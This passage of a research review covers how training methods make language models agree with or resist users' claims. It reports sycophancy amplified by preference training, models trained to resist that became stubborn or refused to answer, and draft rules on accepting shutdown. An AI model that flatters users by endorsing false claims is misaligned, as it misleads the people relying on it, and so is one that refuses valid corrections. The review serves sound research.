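OpenAI had addressed factual mistakes more directly in August, when an update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). Under an older version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. That version also included an example in which two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof and should get the same mark. The model can judge the claim and ignore the person in this case because it can see everything it needs. The example doesn't settle what to do when the proof is missing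 and the model has only the student's word.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how far to believe a confident user is often difficult. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters.

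Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should by default treat a user as a relatively but not unconditionally trusted adult member of the public. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the message and choosing the response that would work best for all of them. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a franker answer about drug doses, but Claude should remember that people sometimes pretend to be doctors. The constitution also says Claude should hold calibrated beliefs and not give vague answers just to placate someone.

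The constitution's exercise of imagining everyone who might send a message is very close to choosing a comparison group, but its main purpose is to judge what people might do with an answer. A group of people who mean no harm can still be wrong most of the time. For example, nearly everyone who asks which cream to buy for a yeast infection has an innocent purpose, but many of them have misdiagnosed themselves.

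Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, focuses mainly on control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept being shut down and must abandon a task they can finish only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Such rules require a coding agent to obey a developer who orders it to leave out a null check, but they don't cover whether it should believe her, or whether a one-minute search is worthwhile before it tells her that the code is safe.

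## Training models to defer selectively

Documents such as the Model Spec affect a model mainly through training, but ordinary preference training is a poor way to teach a model how far to believe a user. Human raters pick the answer they prefer. They seldom know how often users such as patients or tenants are right, and they may share those users' mistaken beliefs.

### What preference training rewards

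Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the raters' choices change a model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) Suppose a user says something false, and the model can either agree or correct the user. Ideally, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. It follows that

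odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average e^(βr) of agreeing replies / average e^(βr) of correcting replies)

This looks like Bayes' rule, but the ratio depends on what raters like rather than how often users are right. If the ratio is 2, a model that would have agreed 30 percent of the time will agree 46 percent of the time. A model that would have agreed 2 percent of the time rises only to 4 percent, so a model that already knows the answer is still unlikely to agree with a mistaken user.

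The researchers took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers drew more replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score, the model agreed with the user's wrong answer more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

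The harm is probably greatest where raters make the same mistakes as users. In Kim's St. Louis survey, 89 percent of respondents wrongly thought the law forbids firing someone out of personal dislike. If raters believed the same and chose answers that matched their beliefs, they would prefer the false answer about eight times as often as the true one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but did not test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right.

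One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is the natural logarithm of the ratio above, divided by β. It would bring the 46 percent back down to 30. But this requires knowing which claims are false, and penalising all agreement would make the model resist correct claims too.

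Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method with the reward model behind Claude 2. They inserted an explicit request for truthful answers into the conversations it scored, and its top-ranked replies became more truthful. The request can help when the reward model has learned the relevant facts, but it can't establish whether a developer is right about private code.

### Training a model to be consistent

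Atwell and colleagues replace the raters' preferences with a calculation from the model's own probabilities. In their method, BASIL, they prompt a model for how likely a statement X is, how likely some evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X after seeing E. If the model gives 30, 60 and 20 percent, the implied probability is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or 56 percent. A model that gives 75 percent when prompted for this probability directly is off by 19 percentage points.

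The researchers asked each question directly, then repeated it after adding that the user or a named third party believed X. They used three tasks: predicting how an unfinished conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. The method does not require knowing the correct answers, so it works even for moral questions.

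They then trained a small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, in two ways. BayesSFT fine-tunes the model on 600 of its own answers that came closest to the implied probabilities. BayesDPO trains it on pairs of answers to prefer the one closer to the implied probability. Both significantly reduced the model's inconsistency. The table gives the average effect of an opinion as the factor by which it multiplied the odds of X.

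| Model | Third party's opinion | User's opinion | User's opinion, sampling five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| After BayesSFT | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| After BayesDPO | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

BayesDPO did better here than BayesSFT. BayesSFT made the model treat users and third parties more alike, but partly by giving third parties more influence. The user's influence also grew under BayesSFT when the researchers sampled five answers per question.

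A consistent model can still be badly wrong about users. Suppose a model believes that 90 percent of women with a yeast infection say they have one, and that 5 percent of women without one say so. The likelihood ratio is 18, so a patient's claim would raise the probability that she has one from 20 to 82 percent. BASIL would find no error. But the figures McLellan and colleagues report for a self-diagnosis kit give a ratio of about 1.6, which would raise the probability only to 29 percent.

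The training also rewards the model for giving the same answer whether or not the user has expressed an opinion, even though Atwell and colleagues accept that an opinion can be evidence. Ignoring the opinion would be a mistake when the user is a developer who knows her own code. To teach selective deference, a company could treat the user's claim as the evidence E and take the two likelihoods from an audit instead of from the model.

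### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Another approach is to write a program that reasons correctly and train the model to copy it. Qiu and colleagues did this with a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds, and learns after each round which flight the user preferred. The assistant must infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. They trained one copy of a model on the user's actual choices and another on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule to the choices made so far. Because the program had only those choices to work from, its recommendations were sometimes wrong.

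Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues re-examined these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026). The copy trained on the program's recommendations matched them 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the copy trained on the true choices. This measure favours the first copy, which had practised matching the program. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues transplanted the first copy's internal estimates of the user's preferences into the second, the second copy's recommendations moved closer to the program's. Training on the program's recommendations had evidently improved the first copy's estimates as well as its final answers.

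Training on the program's answers rewards a model for updating as much as the evidence warrants, whereas training on true answers can reward a guess that the evidence didn't support. A company could apply this method to factual claims by simulating patients, tenants and developers who are right as often as audits suggest real ones are, calculating how much each claim should change the model's beliefs, and training the model to update by that amount. This is an extrapolation, because the flight task concerns preferences, on which the user is the authority. The model would also learn any mistakes in the audits.

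### Teaching a model both to resist and to accept

Models can also learn from examples of good and bad persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), two small models argued about trivia questions, using logic, emotional appeals or claims of credibility. The researchers branched each conversation into several possible replies and scored each reply by whether its answer was correct and how many correct answers followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, with equal numbers of cases where the model should hold firm and cases where it should give way.

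The table shows how a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did on a test where half of the challenges were right.

| Training | Correct when the challenge was wrong | Correct when the challenge was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Training the model only to resist pushback almost eliminated its ability to learn from a correction, an extreme case of the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and accepting useful corrections. It also didn't make the model better at defending correct answers, probably because some training runs produced models that refused to answer.

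Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that they could predict whether a smaller model with the balanced training would switch answers 96 percent of the time, using the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the proposed one. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference, so the model had learned to judge the claim rather than the speaker. This works for trivia, where a model can often recognise the right answer when given it. It would not help with a developer's statement about a client's data, which the model cannot recognise as true.

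### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, is a way to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. It rewards people for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, apply it to a model's own replies. The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, after a user has given an opinion, and each reply also predicts how common the answer "true" will be. The main part of the reward for an answer is

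ln(share of replies that gave this answer / share the replies predicted)

Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true. If 30 percent of the replies disagree, but every reply predicted that only 20 percent would, each reply that disagrees gets a reward of ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and each that agrees gets ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. Training then makes disagreement more likely. A second part of the reward, for predicting the split accurately, keeps the predictions from drifting.

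In a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy on questions with such an opinion rose from 80 to 93 percent. Three of the four other small models hardly changed on this test. An older method that trains on known correct answers did slightly better with about an eightieth of the computing power, so the Truth Serum is mainly attractive where correct answers are scarce.

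Its measure of sycophancy counts every changed answer, even a change from wrong to right, so a model that ignored all users would get a perfect score. In two training runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would also preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. The reward may help a model resist pressure, but the model can't learn from it which users to believe.

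### Users' corrections as training data

Users often tell models they are wrong, and researchers disagree about whether developers should train on these corrections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took real conversations in which users were dissatisfied and had GPT-4o mini write better answers, sometimes showing it the user's complaint and sometimes only the original request. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers.

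On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, including the complaints improved results in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the other. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, it worsened results in all four, and one model's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Praise was unreliable too, because some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues conclude that feedback is a noisy signal.

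Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but automated judges fail to detect the improvement. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70 to 89 percent for a large model, and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. When only the revision made with feedback resolved the issue, a strong model acting as judge chose that revision just 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. The judge seemed to favour better style over corrected content.

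"Resolved" here means that the new answer addressed the feedback, which doesn't prove that the user was right. If a tenant objected that landlords can't evict anyone in winter and the model rewrote its answer to agree, the issue would count as resolved. Even on whether the answer addressed the feedback, the automated measure agreed poorly with human checkers on the real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24.

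Better evidence comes from a second experiment, where the researchers planted errors in good answers and wrote accurate feedback explaining how to fix them. The feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86 to 96 percent for the large model and from 43 to 78 percent for the small one. In a smaller sample, just saying that the answer was wrong also helped. But every answer in this experiment contained an error, so the complaint was always justified.

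Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they haven't overturned the results on WildBench, but their findings raise the possibility that the judge used there missed some real improvements. Neither study measured how often users' corrections were true.

A company could check a sample of each kind of correction and train only on the kinds that are usually right. Developers' reports of crashes would probably qualify, but their theories about the cause might not.

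### A test that scores both errors

A test of whether any of this training teaches domain-calibrated deference would need true and false claims from several domains, in the same proportions as real users make them. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims in every domain can't show whether a model has learned how often users are right in each one.

Suppose the test consists of disagreements between users and a model on yes-or-no questions in two domains. In real use, the user is right in 80 percent of the disagreements about software and 20 percent of those about housing law. The table shows how often three simple rules would give the right answer if half the questions came from each domain.

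| Rule | Users right half the time in both domains | Users right at the real rates |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the user | 50% | 50% |
| Never follow the user | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the user only on software | 50% | 80% |

The third rule does better only when the test contains true and false claims in realistic proportions. It still accepts every false claim about software and rejects every true one about housing law, so the test should report separate rates of sycophancy and stubbornness for each domain. A model that also weighs the user's reasons, or asks for them, could lower both rates.

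Such a test would have to be large. In the invented example, only 80 of the 1,000 tenants were right where the model was wrong, so at that rate collecting 100 such cases would take 1,250 checked claims in each domain. The test should include domains that the model never saw in training, to show whether the model can estimate reliability or has only memorised a few rates. It should also separate passing remarks from objections.

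Some existing benchmarks cover part of this. The test by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues scores models both for accepting wrong challenges and for rejecting right ones, but it covers only trivia, and half of its challenges are right by design. The benchmark by He and colleagues also scores both errors, but it gives no weight to users' unsupported claims. SWE-Journey varies how reliable users are, but its users are simulated. MedRedFlag uses questions from real patients, but none of the questions are sound.

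Existing studies, such as Kim's survey of workers and Ferris and colleagues' tests for yeast infections, could supply some of the missing rates. Researchers could turn these results into conversations with the same proportions of true and false claims. They would need to check that the law hadn't changed since Kim's survey, and reword the cases so that a model couldn't recall the published answers.
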